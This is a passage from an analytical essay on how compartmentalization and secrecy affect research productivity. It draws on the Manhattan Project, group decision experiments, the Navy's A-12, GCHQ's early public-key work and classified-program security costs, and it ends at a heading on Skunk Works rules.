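On this evidence, compartments and related restrictions might have delayed the project by about six months to a year. The delay could have reached eighteen months only if the individual delays followed one after another or if some losses left no trace. Szilard believed there were such losses, and that the biggest was the inventions nobody made because people with the talent to improve isotope separation lacked the basic facts. He predicted a rapid succession of inventions if the government lifted the compartments. The centrifuge became a standard method of enriching uranium decades later, though that does not mean Westinghouse could have made it work in 1942.

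His judgment was uneven on other points. He thought the production reactors and K-25 each had hardly more than an even chance of working, and both worked. Much of his memo also concerns ordinary management. He attributes a four-month delay to the choice of an unsuitable engineering firm and a five-month delay to the decision to build an experimental reactor in Tennessee instead of near Chicago. He would have replied that the scientists could have prevented both mistakes if they had been able to discuss the decisions and record a joint opinion.

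One of Szilard's complaints bears directly on *m*. Du Pont asked the Chicago scientists only what distance between reactors would be safe. They made the most pessimistic assumptions and said ten miles, and the design used that spacing. Szilard thought they would have given a very different answer if du Pont had shown them the whole problem and asked for a compromise between safety and cost. Du Pont did send blueprints, but even competent scientists could not tell from them whether the plant would work. Szilard wrote that it was "physically impossible" to pass on knowledge as "a well-wrapped package". Abelson's single page is a counterexample, but it met a need that Oppenheimer already understood.

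Morale also suffered, which no record of waiting time would show. Fermi would help when asked but stopped taking the initiative. Szilard thought the mood in Chicago could be plotted by counting the office lights still on after dinner, and in February 1944 he wrote that they were out. It is hard to tell how much of this came from compartmentalization, since he also describes scientists who resented du Pont, shifting orders from Washington and the treatment of foreign-born colleagues.

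### What Groves's defenders can claim

In *Groves and the Scientists*, the historian Goldberg (1995) sides with Groves. He argues that Groves understood something popular histories tend to miss, that the scientists' work was crucial but only one of the project's many critical parts. Groves also had to buy land, build towns, find labor and start up factories of a kind nobody had built before. Some of the scientists saw it the same way. Groves recalls that the physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed setting up Los Alamos so early because it would take people from the biggest job, producing the material. Lawrence thought thirty scientists could design the bomb in three months.

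If Goldberg is right about the proportions, a delay in the laboratories could hold up the bomb only when a factory was waiting for a result. In the formula, *s* was probably high for the people who ran the factories, since an operator at Oak Ridge rarely needed an idea from a chemist in Chicago. The value of *s* was lower for designers who had to make physics, metallurgy and explosives fit together. Groves and Oppenheimer may each have been right about the part of the project they knew best. Szilard's list mostly concerns the years before Groves took over, so he and Groves were partly arguing about different periods.

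Los Alamos's success may have had little to do with the colloquium. The laboratory did different work from the closed sites, had an unusual concentration of talent and started after others had done much of the early research, so comparing them cannot show whether the colloquium helped. A better test would compare the same people on the same work before and after they learned more, as happened with the laboratory's punched-card computing group.

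The German project, another common comparison, is not a clear case for openness either, because its researchers failed to combine their ideas when nobody brought them together. In the Nuclear Museum's account, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes many small teams with no central committee, whose physicists did not work with chemists and industry as the Americans did. The Americans consulted chemists about boron and other impurities in their graphite, while the Germans found that graphite did not work for them.

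Secrets did leak from the open laboratory at Los Alamos, where at least two scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Szilard had assured Bush that no scientist in history had ever betrayed the government he worked for in wartime. Fuchs passed on detailed information about the design of the weapons, and Hall's material on implosion, the method of squeezing a core with explosives, supplemented and confirmed Fuchs's information. According to Williams's *The Fuchs Case*, American codebreakers discovered Fuchs's spying only in 1949, when they deciphered wartime messages from the Soviet embassy.

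Neither man's spying seems to have slowed the work at Los Alamos, so it is not evidence that the colloquium hurt productivity, though it is evidence that openness carried a security risk. Tighter compartments might have limited what each man could collect and made it less likely that the two spies' reports would confirm each other, but they would not have stopped a physicist from passing on his own work. Groves's rule also gave less protection than it seems, because it did nothing to identify the spies.

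### Groups that can talk and still don't

The formula assumes that people in the same compartment always share their ideas with each other. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption with an experiment called the hidden profile. Each group member receives some facts that everyone has and some that no one else has. The shared facts favor a worse option, and only the full set shows that another option is better.

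For example, suppose three managers at the battery company must choose between two coatings. All three know four advantages of coating A. Coating B has six, but each manager knows only two of them, and no two managers know the same ones. Each knows four points for A and two for B, so each comes to the meeting in favor of A. They are in the same room and free to speak, and if they share everything they know, B wins six to four.

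Groups often choose the equivalent of coating A. Jarrett (2009) describes a meta-analysis of 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups and more than 17,000 people, which found that groups spent most of their time on information that everybody already had. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years and found a correlation of 0.56 between how much of their private information groups pooled and how good their decisions were. That is a strong correlation for this kind of research, and it implies that differences in pooling account for about 31 percent of the variation in decision quality.

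*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* found that groups chose the inferior option most of the time even when the experiment gave members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, so different goals or low motivation seem unlikely to fully explain the failures. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, attribute the failures mainly to members pooling too little information overall, rather than to a bias toward shared facts. They also found that groups did not always solve the problem even when the discussion went well, so part of the difficulty lies with the individuals.

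Groups probably perform worse in these experiments than they would in a research laboratory. Researchers design the tasks so that the shared facts favor the wrong answer, and the groups are small and meet briefly. Jarrett also reports that groups did better on problems with a demonstrably correct answer than on matters of opinion. Many problems in physics have such an answer. Feynman's suggestion could be tested in half an hour, though choosing how to cool a reactor was much more a matter of judgment.

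The project's executive committee in 1942 was in a similar position to the three managers, although its members knew they had different information. Urey, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, each led one of the competing projects and, by Szilard's account, had only limited knowledge of each other's work. None of them could argue for his own project without embarrassment, and each went out of his way to be fair when judging a rival's. Ending compartmentalization would have given them more facts but would not have removed the embarrassment.

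The experiments suggest a correction to the formula, because an open organization would also miss some of the useful pairs that lie in different groups. Compartments are responsible only for the additional misses. If *f* is the share of those pairs that would meet without compartments, the loss is (1 − *s*) × (*f* − *m*). With *f* at 0.7, again an illustrative value, the earlier losses of 10 and 30 percent fall to 4 and 18 percent. An organization with a habit like the colloquium therefore loses more from compartments than one that already shares badly.

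## Work done without knowing its purpose

Technicians could not attend the Los Alamos colloquium, and some of the people who did the laboratory's calculations worked for months without knowing what the numbers meant. Hiding a task's purpose can reduce an organization's productivity because people who don't know how others will use a result may miss errors and better methods, lose interest in the work, or leave. At the battery company, a tester who knows the cells are for cold places will question a curve that drops at minus ten degrees, but one told only to fill in a table may just record it.

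### The punched-card group

To choose a design for the plutonium bomb, the Los Alamos physicists had to calculate how its core would behave as explosives squeezed it. They used IBM punched-card machines that were built for business accounting and arrived in April 1944. As Lewis describes in *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a deck of cards held the state of the bomb at one moment. Operators ran the deck through about a dozen machine steps to calculate the bomb's state a moment later, then repeated the process. About twenty people kept this going around the clock, six days a week. Naomi Livesay, a mathematician, supervised them and designed the wiring that controlled the machines.

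Most of the operators were soldiers from the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit for recruits with technical training. Archer (2021) reports in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* that none of the operators had run such machines before, but that the detachment's average score on the Army's classification test was the highest of any unit. Feynman recalls that the Army put these soldiers in barracks and told them nothing. They punched numbers they did not understand, and the work went very slowly.

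Stanley Frankel, the physicist who had started the operation, had stopped supervising it and was busy making a machine print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. In January 1945 Feynman took over from him and concluded that the real trouble was that the soldiers didn't know what their calculations were for. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers, and Feynman gave a lecture explaining the work. The soldiers now knew, for instance, that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy. Feynman describes a "complete transformation" in which they worked at night without supervision and invented several of the programs the group used.

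Feynman's best example comes from shortly before the first bomb test in July 1945. The physicist Robert Christy needed results for the final design within about a month. The operators cleared every other problem off the machines, but errors still threatened to delay them. They had noticed that an error on one card spread only to the neighboring cards in each round. When they found an error, they took about ten cards around it and ran this small deck through quickly while the full deck of fifty continued, then used the small deck to correct the large one. When Feynman came back from three days away after his wife's death and tried to intervene, they told him to get out, and they finished on time.

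### How much faster the group became

Feynman says the group finished three problems in the nine months before he took over and nine in the three months after his lecture, "nearly ten times as fast". *Richard P. Feynman* (Templeton, 2023), an article in the laboratory's Los Alamos magazine, gives a smaller gain, from three months per calculation to less than three weeks. It credits Feynman but does not mention the lecture. *Computing at LASL in the 1940s and 1950s* (Lazarus, Voorhees and colleagues, 1978), a laboratory history, gives Feynman's figures but attributes the gain to "later methods". It also cites his talk, so it may not be an independent source.

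Christy noted that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month and concluded that each took only two or three weeks. Feynman replied that each took much longer, but that the group was running several at once. Output had risen a good deal more than the speed of any single problem.

The technical histories confirm the rate Feynman gave for the period after the lecture, but not the one he gave for the period before it. Archer reports that the group finished less than one simulation a month at first, then twelve from April to July 1945, or three a month. Lewis counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944 and seventeen in 1945. Feynman remembered three by the end of 1944. If Archer and Lewis count the same things, the group finished between eight and eleven problems in its first twelve months.

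| Account | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 problems in 3 months | 9 times |
| Templeton | 3 months each | Under 3 weeks each | More than 4 times |
| Archer, with counts from Lewis | 8 to 11 problems in 12 months | 12 problems in 4 months | About 3 to 4.5 times |

The last row is probably closest to the truth. Even the starting figure of three months per problem is doubtful. Lewis also gives three months for the first problem, but according to Archer the machines started within a week of arriving and finished in May 1944, so the problem took eight weeks at most.

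Several other things changed around the time of the lecture. IBM had built new multiplying machines for the laboratory, some of which could also divide, so the operators no longer had to look up reciprocals on a separate deck of cards. But these machines had been running since November 1944, and the group finished nothing in March 1945. Output did not jump immediately after Frankel left in January, either. In April a new mathematician, Richard Hamming, joined to help with the programming, and Feynman became acting head of the group while its leader was in the hospital with a broken leg.

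Archer attributes a major part of the gain to a change of method. The group had been running one problem at a time, which left some machines idle while the deck was at others. The operators then gave each problem its own color of card, which let them run up to three at once. If that doubled or tripled output, everything else together contributed a factor of between one and a little over two.

How much credit the lecture deserves therefore depends largely on who thought of the colored cards, and why. Lewis credits the soldiers and places the idea after the lecture, while Los Alamos National Laboratory credits Feynman's refinement of the process. Anyone watching the room could have noticed the idle machines without knowing about the bomb. The lecture is more likely to have helped the soldiers come up with the small-deck trick, since it helps to know that neighboring cards describe neighboring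 parts of the same object.

The timing is not firm evidence either. Archer writes that Feynman "probably" gave the explanation in April 1945, after the month with no finished problems, so Archer may have inferred the date partly from the jump in output. A counterexample comes from May 1944, when the group's repairman, a drafted IBM technician named John Johnston, suggested using a faster multiplier he had seen at the company, which led to the new machines. If the lecture came in 1945, Johnston presumably drew on his knowledge of the task to make one of the group's most useful suggestions before anyone had officially told him what the calculations were for.

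The lecture still looks worthwhile. If it took two hours, it used a combined forty hours of the twenty operators' time. A 5 percent gain in their productivity would have made up for that in one forty-hour week.

### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

Ignorance slowed the operators' work, and at Oak Ridge it could have killed people. Feynman tells this story in the same 1975 talk. Los Alamos had sent the plant instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the staff kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see for himself. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all the information about Los Alamos in one place, but eventually let him go.

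At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. They saw no reason not to. Enough uranium-235 in one place will start a chain reaction, and the radiation can kill people nearby. The Army had considered this danger and dismissed it because it knew roughly how much metal a bomb needed (Feynman says 20 kilograms "or whatever it was") and that the plant would never hold that much purified material. It did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. Feynman recalled that in water, a hundredth of the amount could be enough for a chain reaction.

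Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where material would collect. At Los Alamos, Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. When Feynman went to Oak Ridge, he found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes far enough apart.

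The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff the safety rules without the physics. Feynman answered that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The stacks of boxes on either side of the wall support his argument, since a limit on the number of boxes in a room would have allowed both. The colonel thought for five minutes and gave permission. The plant's staff then formed groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant that would handle the enriched material so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous buildup.

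Some months later the engineers asked Feynman to check the blueprints. He could not read them, so he pointed at a symbol he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault there. They had missed it even though they knew the physics by then, so telling people the purpose of their work did not remove the need for an outsider to check it.

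Under compartmentalization, people at Los Alamos knew what was dangerous, people at Oak Ridge knew how they stored the uranium, and nobody in either place knew to ask the other. An accident would have stopped production at a plant the whole project was waiting for. However, the claim that the plant would have blown up is Feynman's alone, and he made it while entertaining an audience thirty years later. The plant had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium when Segrè visited, so the danger was some way off, and somebody else might have noticed it in time. The security rule was also relaxed twice, for Segrè and for Feynman.

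### Recruiting and keeping people

Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse who became Oppenheimer's associate director, left Los Alamos in April 1943 after about six weeks. Groves had reprimanded Oppenheimer for discussing plutonium production with Compton in Chicago. In his resignation letter, Condon wrote that he could not judge whether such strict security was necessary, because he did not know how much spying there was, but that he found it "morbidly depressing". The dispute over compartmentalization set off his departure, but talk of censoring mail and isolating the staff from the outside world also troubled him. Those are forms of external secrecy, so his departure was only partly a cost of compartmentalization.

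Few others seem to have followed him. Lewis notes that the laboratory's planners expected about 300 staff, and that by the end of the war roughly 7,000 people lived and worked on the site. Some had accepted jobs knowing almost nothing about them. Josephine Powers applied by mail to a laboratory whose name and location she did not know, and Eleanor Ewing agreed to leave a tedious teaching job in Connecticut for an unidentified project in New Mexico.

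Telling people the secret was nevertheless a good way to recruit them. When Wilson wanted Feynman for the uranium work at Princeton, he told him the secret first, expecting that he would join once he knew. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis, but worked on it for only about three minutes. He was afraid that Germany would build the bomb first, and by four o'clock that afternoon he had a desk on the project. Few companies can offer a reason that strong, so secrecy would probably deter more people in peacetime than it did during the war.

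Most peacetime evidence concerns publication. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same young biologists and found that companies tended to offer lower salaries if they let researchers publish and follow their own questions. Researchers appear to accept less money for that freedom, so a company that takes it away should expect to pay more for the same person.

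AI companies have faced the same problem. Apple announced in late 2016 that its AI researchers could publish, after critics had long argued that its ban on publishing made it hard to hire them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had made publication harder, and this had contributed to some departures, according to current and former researchers cited by the *Financial Times* in April 2025. People who leave over a policy are the most likely to complain about it to a newspaper, so the report is weak evidence about how many left. Researchers inside a strict compartment might lose more than those who cannot publish, because even their colleagues would not know what they had achieved. High pay and access to very large computers may keep many of them anyway.

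### People who worked well without knowing

Alongside the punched-card group, Los Alamos had about 25 people, many of them women, who did calculations on desk machines. Nobody gave them a lecture like Feynman's, yet they worked fast. In March 1944, before the IBM machines arrived, they tested the procedure by passing cards from person to person, with each doing a single operation, and reached the speed that the physicists expected of the machines. The following month they raced the machines and kept pace for about two days, until they tired. Their supervisor broke each problem into exact steps, and supervisors checked the results, so many of the errors that a better informed operator might have noticed were found anyway.

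Some of them did know a little about the purpose, however. In an account from the Nuclear Museum, one woman who did such calculations knew that the work was connected with the war and would probably end it quickly if it succeeded. She asked no more questions. Similar knowledge excited the soldiers at Feynman's lecture, who said "We're fighting a war!" People may need only a sentence or two about why their work matters to care about it. A company could tell everyone that much without revealing a design, though workers would need more detailed knowledge to spot a dangerous stack of boxes.

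At Oak Ridge, young women, many just out of high school, operated the electromagnetic separation machines at Y-12 without knowing what the machines made. In his memoir, *The Road to Trinity*, Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who managed the project under Groves, describes a production race that these operators won against Lawrence's scientists, who had developed the process. Nichols thought the operators did better because they followed instructions, while the scientists kept stopping to investigate why a dial had moved. This is the best evidence for Groves's belief that curiosity slows work down, although it comes from one of his own officers. The race also measured output from a settled process, whereas research may require finding out why the dial moved.

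Workers can also benefit when others know less about them. *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein's study of a mobile phone factory in China, found that assembly workers hid their improvements whenever managers were watching. When he put curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by 10 to 15 percent. But the curtains only kept managers from seeing in. The workers behind them could still see everything their own line was doing and teach each other shortcuts. Need-to-know restricts what workers can see, and the stricter levels in the RAND framework add monitoring and logs. An AI company at those levels would watch its researchers more closely while telling them less, so Bernstein's result gives it no reason to expect a gain.

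## Knowledge that does not reach other classified programs

Los Alamos could warn Oak Ridge about uranium solutions because people at each site knew the other existed. People in separate classified programs often don't know about each other's programs, since the government does not admit that some special access programs exist. An engineer in one program may not know that a team in another has already solved his problem, so his program pays to solve it again. Mistakes also last longer when the people who could spot them work in another program.

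Quist's example of such a mistake is the British navy's choice of a system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913. Secrecy about the candidate systems and the selection was a major reason the navy picked an inferior one, which harmed it severely at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Repeated work is harder to document, because the people who could notice it are not allowed to discuss their work with each other. Quist lists it among the indirect costs of classification, which he says nobody has measured well.

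### The Navy's A-12

The best-known American case concerns stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect by radar. In 1984 the US Navy invited several companies to compete to build the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers. Two of them had stealth experience from secret Air Force programs. Northrop was developing the B-2 bomber, and Lockheed had built the F-117A. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, bidding together, beat a team led by Northrop. In January 1988 they signed a contract for eight prototypes with a ceiling price of $4.8 billion. The A-12 was itself a special access program.

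According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991), the biggest problem was the airframe's advanced composite material, because neither contractor had enough experience with it. They had also allowed only nine months from design to assembly, instead of the usual fourteen. By January 1991 the aircraft was 8,000 pounds overweight. *A-12 Contract and Material*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, puts the expected cost at completion at $7.5 billion by the Navy's estimate and $5.4 billion by the contractors'. The first flight had slipped from June 1990 to September 1992. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused a bailout, and the Navy canceled the contract on January 7, 1991 and soon demanded about $1.35 billion back.

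The companies sued, arguing that they had fallen behind because the government had not shared what it knew about stealth from earlier programs. In contract law this is a "superior knowledge" claim, which alleges that the government withheld information vital to the job that the contractor could not get elsewhere. If the companies were right, the Navy was paying them to relearn what the Air Force had already paid Northrop and Lockheed to find out.

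The law professor Donohue (2011) reports in *High Court Hears Oral Argument in State Secrets Privilege Case* that the companies argued the contract relied on the government supplying classified technical information later. In the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, government lawyers answered that the contract listed the information the Navy would supply and did not promise access to other special access programs. The companies had not made their bid conditional on such access, and had assured the Navy that their team had "real world experience" of stealth. General Dynamics had also hired Lockheed as a subcontractor because it considered Lockheed's help critical.

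The brief is one party's argument, but some of its points do not depend on what people in the B-2 program knew. The Navy warned the companies before the award that they seemed to be underestimating the aircraft's weight by thousands of pounds. They rejected the warning and put off a more accurate estimate until they had the contract, largely for business reasons. They also bid 7.5 percent below their own cost estimate. Northrop's team bid $563 million more, and the two sides dispute whether its experience with the B-2 explains the difference. The Navy's formal analysis attributed most of the difference to inflation forecasts, business arrangements and bidding strategy.

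Nobody could settle the main question in open court because the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence when disclosure would endanger national security. On May 23, 2011, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that when protecting secrets makes it impossible to try a contractor's plausible defense, a court should leave both sides where they stood on the day they filed suit. According to Justice Antonin Scalia's figures, quoted by Courthouse News, the companies had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.68 billion from the government. The justices sent the case back to a lower court. More than 22 years after the cancellation, Spiers wrote in *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* that the dispute was still unresolved.

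The A-12 is therefore weak evidence that withheld knowledge causes repeated work. The companies' claim is plausible, since they struggled with stealth materials that others had already worked with, but the same secrecy prevented the courts from testing it. A Pentagon analyst told the magazine that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas also withheld useful technologies from each other because they were competing on a new Air Force fighter. They might have done the same on an unclassified aircraft.

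### Review from outside the program

The A-12 gives better evidence of how classification hinders review. The Pentagon had an office that routinely checked cost and schedule data on large contracts, and it often found problems before the armed services reported them. Abba (2026), then the office's senior analyst, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that it could not check the A-12 because the program was too highly classified. It got access only because Cheney ordered a review of all major new aircraft. On March 26, 1990, a colleague of Abba's received his security briefing, looked at the data and reported the same day that the contract was a disaster. Gary Christle, who ran the office, checked the figures and warned that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion, while the Navy and the contractors were still forecasting that costs would stay below it.

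The companies spent $3.88 billion in three years, or about $108 million a month. If Christle's office had seen the data in March 1989, when a Navy analyst first predicted an overrun, the Pentagon could have acted immediately and stopped or changed the program before the companies spent roughly another $1.3 billion. That is the most that one year of blocked review could have cost, because some of the work would have gone ahead anyway.

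The Pentagon probably would not have acted. The Navy analyst had access to the data in 1989 and predicted an overrun of up to $200 million, but the program manager put a lower figure in his reports. That October the Pentagon comptroller's staff warned that the A-12 was two years behind schedule and $500 million over its ceiling, and their superiors shelved the warning. Even Christle's much larger estimate had little effect at first. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard it on April 4, 1990, but trusted the Navy and the contractors, and on April 26 Cheney told Congress that the program was sound. The contractors formally admitted the problems on June 1.

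The Navy's inquiry found that the contractors' cost systems were excellent and that the analysts had read them correctly, but that no manager had relied on the reports. One admiral had suppressed bad news to keep it from interfering with a decision to continue. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes that investigators and officials blamed, along with protective Navy officials, a bureaucracy unwilling to contradict its superiors, and overly optimistic contractors who hid their difficulties. The fixed-price contract gave the companies a reason to hide them, since forecasting an overrun would have reduced their payments.

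Secrecy probably made these failings worse. It kept aides to Cheney and to the Secretary of the Navy away from the program, and officials passed on by word of mouth information they would normally have put in writing. Betti said he had discounted Christle's figure partly because he considered him a "new kid on the block" on the A-12, but Christle was new only because the program had kept his office out. Abba's account is not neutral, since he admired his chief and thinks the Pentagon's inspector general blamed Betti unfairly. The dates of the warnings do not depend on his account.

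Congress had also been poorly informed. By October 1989 it had passed a law requiring regular cost reports on three secret programs, including the A-12 (Congressional Research Service, 1989). Quist cites a *Harvard Law Review* article on the same problem, which argued that the only people with the necessary expertise in a classified project often have a stake in it. An outside reviewer can correct for this with little effort, as the A-12 analyst did in a day, but only if someone in authority is willing to believe him.

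### Public-key cryptography

The invention of public-key cryptography allows a rare comparison between secret and open research because the British government eventually disclosed its secret work on the subject. Traditionally, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys safely was expensive. In a public-key system, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encode a message and keeps private a different key that decodes it.

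James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. He later said he got the idea from a wartime Bell Telephone report, which suggested that a listener could hide speech on a telephone line by adding noise and then subtracting it. For more than three years neither he nor his colleagues found a practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who knew number theory and had joined GCHQ that autumn, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in an evening. His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, then worked out how two people could agree on a key over an open line.

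GCHQ published none of this. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a way of agreeing on keys that matched Williamson's. By April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a working system almost identical to Cocks's. They patented it and started a company, and web browsers later used it to protect online payments. GCHQ disclosed its own work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

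GCHQ took nearly four years to get from the idea of public-key encryption to a method, and the open researchers took about five months. Publication let every number theorist who read the journals see the problem, whereas GCHQ had only the ones it employed. Most of GCHQ's delay seems to have been the wait for someone with the right background to hear about the problem. But this is a single comparison, and luck accounts for much of the difference, since one man at GCHQ solved the problem in an evening.

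The episode provides little evidence about the effects of compartments inside GCHQ, which was open enough for Cocks, a new recruit, to hear about the problem in conversation. Stricter rules might have kept it from him. The episode also does not show that publication in 1973 would have brought online payments sooner, because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time and the large market came with the web in the 1990s. GCHQ suffered the clearest loss. It kept the invention secret for about three and a half years before others found it, and the commercial products came from the open version.

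### The expense of special access

A program that does not share its knowledge also has to pay for guards, vetting and secure rooms. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission, set up to advise the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, tried to work out how much. Its findings are in *Understanding Security Costs*, a chapter of its report *Redefining Security*, which gives the direct costs of security as a share of a program's total operating costs. The last column of the table applies these shares to a program the size of the A-12 contract, only to show the scale.

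| Type of program | Share of operating costs | On $4.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5 to 1 percent | $24 to 48 million |
| Classified, but publicly acknowledged | 1 to 3 percent | $48 to 144 million |
| Unacknowledged | 3 to 10 percent | $144 to 480 million |
| Highest estimate, from one special access manager | 40 percent | $1.9 billion |

On a fixed budget, an unacknowledged program with security costs in the normal range can therefore buy 2 to 10 percent less work than an unclassified one. If security took 40 percent of the budget, the program could buy about 40 percent less, but that figure is one manager's guess about how high the cost might go. Security staff, such as guards and document clerks, account for 60 to 80 percent of what contractors bill for security, and buildings, locks and alarms account for another 10 to 30 percent.

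The commission compared security costs to an iceberg, with inefficiency and lost opportunities below the waterline, and gave two examples. One special access program required a contractor's staff to change planes on every trip to a site near Boston, so that nobody would connect the company with the site. Another contractor wanted to move 170 employees to a contract with the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them already had clearances on record, but the agency required new forms and a new decision for each person, and after six months it had processed 32. If the other 138 had no other work during that time, the contractor lost 69 person-years. They probably had some, so the real loss was smaller, but none of it would count as a security cost.

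Estimates that try to include such losses are much higher and much less reliable. Quist cites a 1952 congressional report as saying that information security can account for up to half the total cost of a classified development project, five times the top of the commission's normal range for unacknowledged programs. Some of the difference may come from the hidden costs, but Quist does not explain how the figure was calculated.

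National totals have similar problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Cold War End Doesn't Ease Secrecy Trend* (1994) reported that protecting secrets might cost the United States more than $16 billion a year, of which contractors accounted for an estimated $13.8 billion. In the official figures for fiscal year 2000, which Quist reports, industry accounts for only about $0.9 billion. Contractors did not cut their spending by more than 90 percent in six years, so the two totals must count different things. The official total for government and industry was about $18 billion by fiscal year 2017, but it covers the whole classification system, from locks to background checks, and does not separate out the cost of special access. The commission's ranges are over thirty years old, but they are still more useful for estimating the cost to a single program.

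### The 1970 task force on secrecy

The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on science, published a report on secrecy by a task force of nine scientists and engineers. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and one member was Edward Teller, whose lack of a clearance had held up conversations with Szilard in 1942. The task force concluded that special access limits were "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs". It thought the government could classify perhaps as much as 90 percent less scientific and technical information, and should concentrate on protecting detailed designs and manufacturing techniques.

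They objected that special access limits the number of capable people who can contribute to a problem. They accepted that it could work in wartime, when most of the best scientists and engineers were doing secret research full time. By 1970 many of the people who could help had only occasional contact with military work, and a short access list would leave most of them out. Quist gives a similar explanation for the success of the Manhattan Project, which employed most of the leading experts in its field. On this view, the damage from a compartment depends largely on how many of the relevant experts are outside it.

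The task force also thought secrecy was lowering the quality of research. Laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the best people, and their scientists were increasingly isolated from peers who could judge their work. One member predicted that if the trend continued, American weapons research would be "little better than mediocre" within a decade. The F-117A, which first flew about eleven years later, suggests that this prediction was too pessimistic, at least for Lockheed, which built it.

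These opinions deserve weight because they came from experienced people, several of whom had spent much of their careers in secret research. But the task force did not measure any delay, and it left the monetary cost of security out of its study. It examined only one special access program, a laser project called Eighth Card, and concluded that the restriction should never have applied to it. As evidence that openness speeds up research, it pointed out that American work on microwave electronics and computers pulled ahead after the government released its wartime results in 1946, and that reactor research accelerated after declassification in the mid-1950s. But these fields were also attracting a great deal of money and commercial interest, and in both cases the government lifted external secrecy, so these examples provide little evidence about compartments.

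The task force doubted that secrecy lasts long enough to justify its costs. It guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, but advised the government not to count on more than one year for anything vital. Outsiders reinvented Cocks's method after about three and a half years, which is between the two figures. A program that gives up several years of outside help to gain a one-year lead loses more than it gains, unless the lead comes at a critical time.

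### Classified journals and conferences

Scientists in secret work could still present results to cleared colleagues at other laboratories and hear their criticism. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes how researchers and managers in the American national laboratories built a classified community during the Cold War, with overlapping committees and its own secret conferences and publications. In June 1985 the Defense Science Board (1985) was still assigning a task force to one of these publications, the *Journal of Defense Research*.

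The overlapping committees may have helped the most. A journal reaches only people who know what to look for, but someone on the committees of two programs can notice that both are working on the same problem. They may not be able to tell either team about the other, but they can ask a manager to give someone access. Oppenheimer did something close to this in 1944, when he told Groves how the Navy's thermal diffusion work could help Oak Ridge.

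These arrangements answer only part of the criticism. The 1970 task force that assessed special access included several senior members of this community. A conference for everyone with a Secret clearance cannot discuss material from a special access program, because most of the audience is not on the program's access list. Such meetings could spread ordinary classified physics between laboratories, but they could not have given the A-12 team what Northrop had learned on the B-2. The officials who controlled the B-2's access list would have had to decide to share that knowledge with a rival company building an aircraft for another service.

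## Skunk Works and the gains from closed teams

The A-12's contractors complained that they lacked stealth knowledge the government already had from earlier programs. Some of that knowledge came from Skunk Works, a small division of Lockheed with its own engineers, workshop and purchasing staff. The engineer Kelly Johnson founded it in 1943 to build a jet fighter, and its later aircraft include the U-2 spy plane, the SR-71 Blackbird and the F-117A. Johnson and his successor, Ben Rich, worked in secret and finished several new aircraft within months and close to budget. But secrecy was only one of several unusual things about Skunk Works.

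### Fewer people to keep informed

Contact between colleagues takes time. Suppose every pair of people on a project has to spend ten minutes a week keeping each other informed. In a team of 25, each person talks to 24 others, which takes four hours, or a tenth of a forty-hour week. In a team of 100, each person spends sixteen and a half hours. A forty-hour week has 240 slots of ten minutes, so a team of *n* people has this much labor left:

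labor left = *n* × (1 − (*n* − 1) ÷ 240)

A team of 25 has the labor of 22.5 people, and a team of 100 has the labor of about 59. The total peaks at about 60 when the team reaches 120. After that, each new member takes more time from the others than the new member adds.

If managers split the 100 into four sealed groups of 25, the total rises from 59 to 90. On these figures, compartments would be worthwhile unless they reduced the value of the work by more than a third. The figures overstate the gain, since nobody on a real project keeps in touch with 99 colleagues. A manager could also save the same hours by excusing the groups from each other's meetings while leaving the files open. Forbidding contact saves more time only if people would otherwise keep following other groups' work, as Groves thought his scientists would.

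### Johnson's fourteen rules

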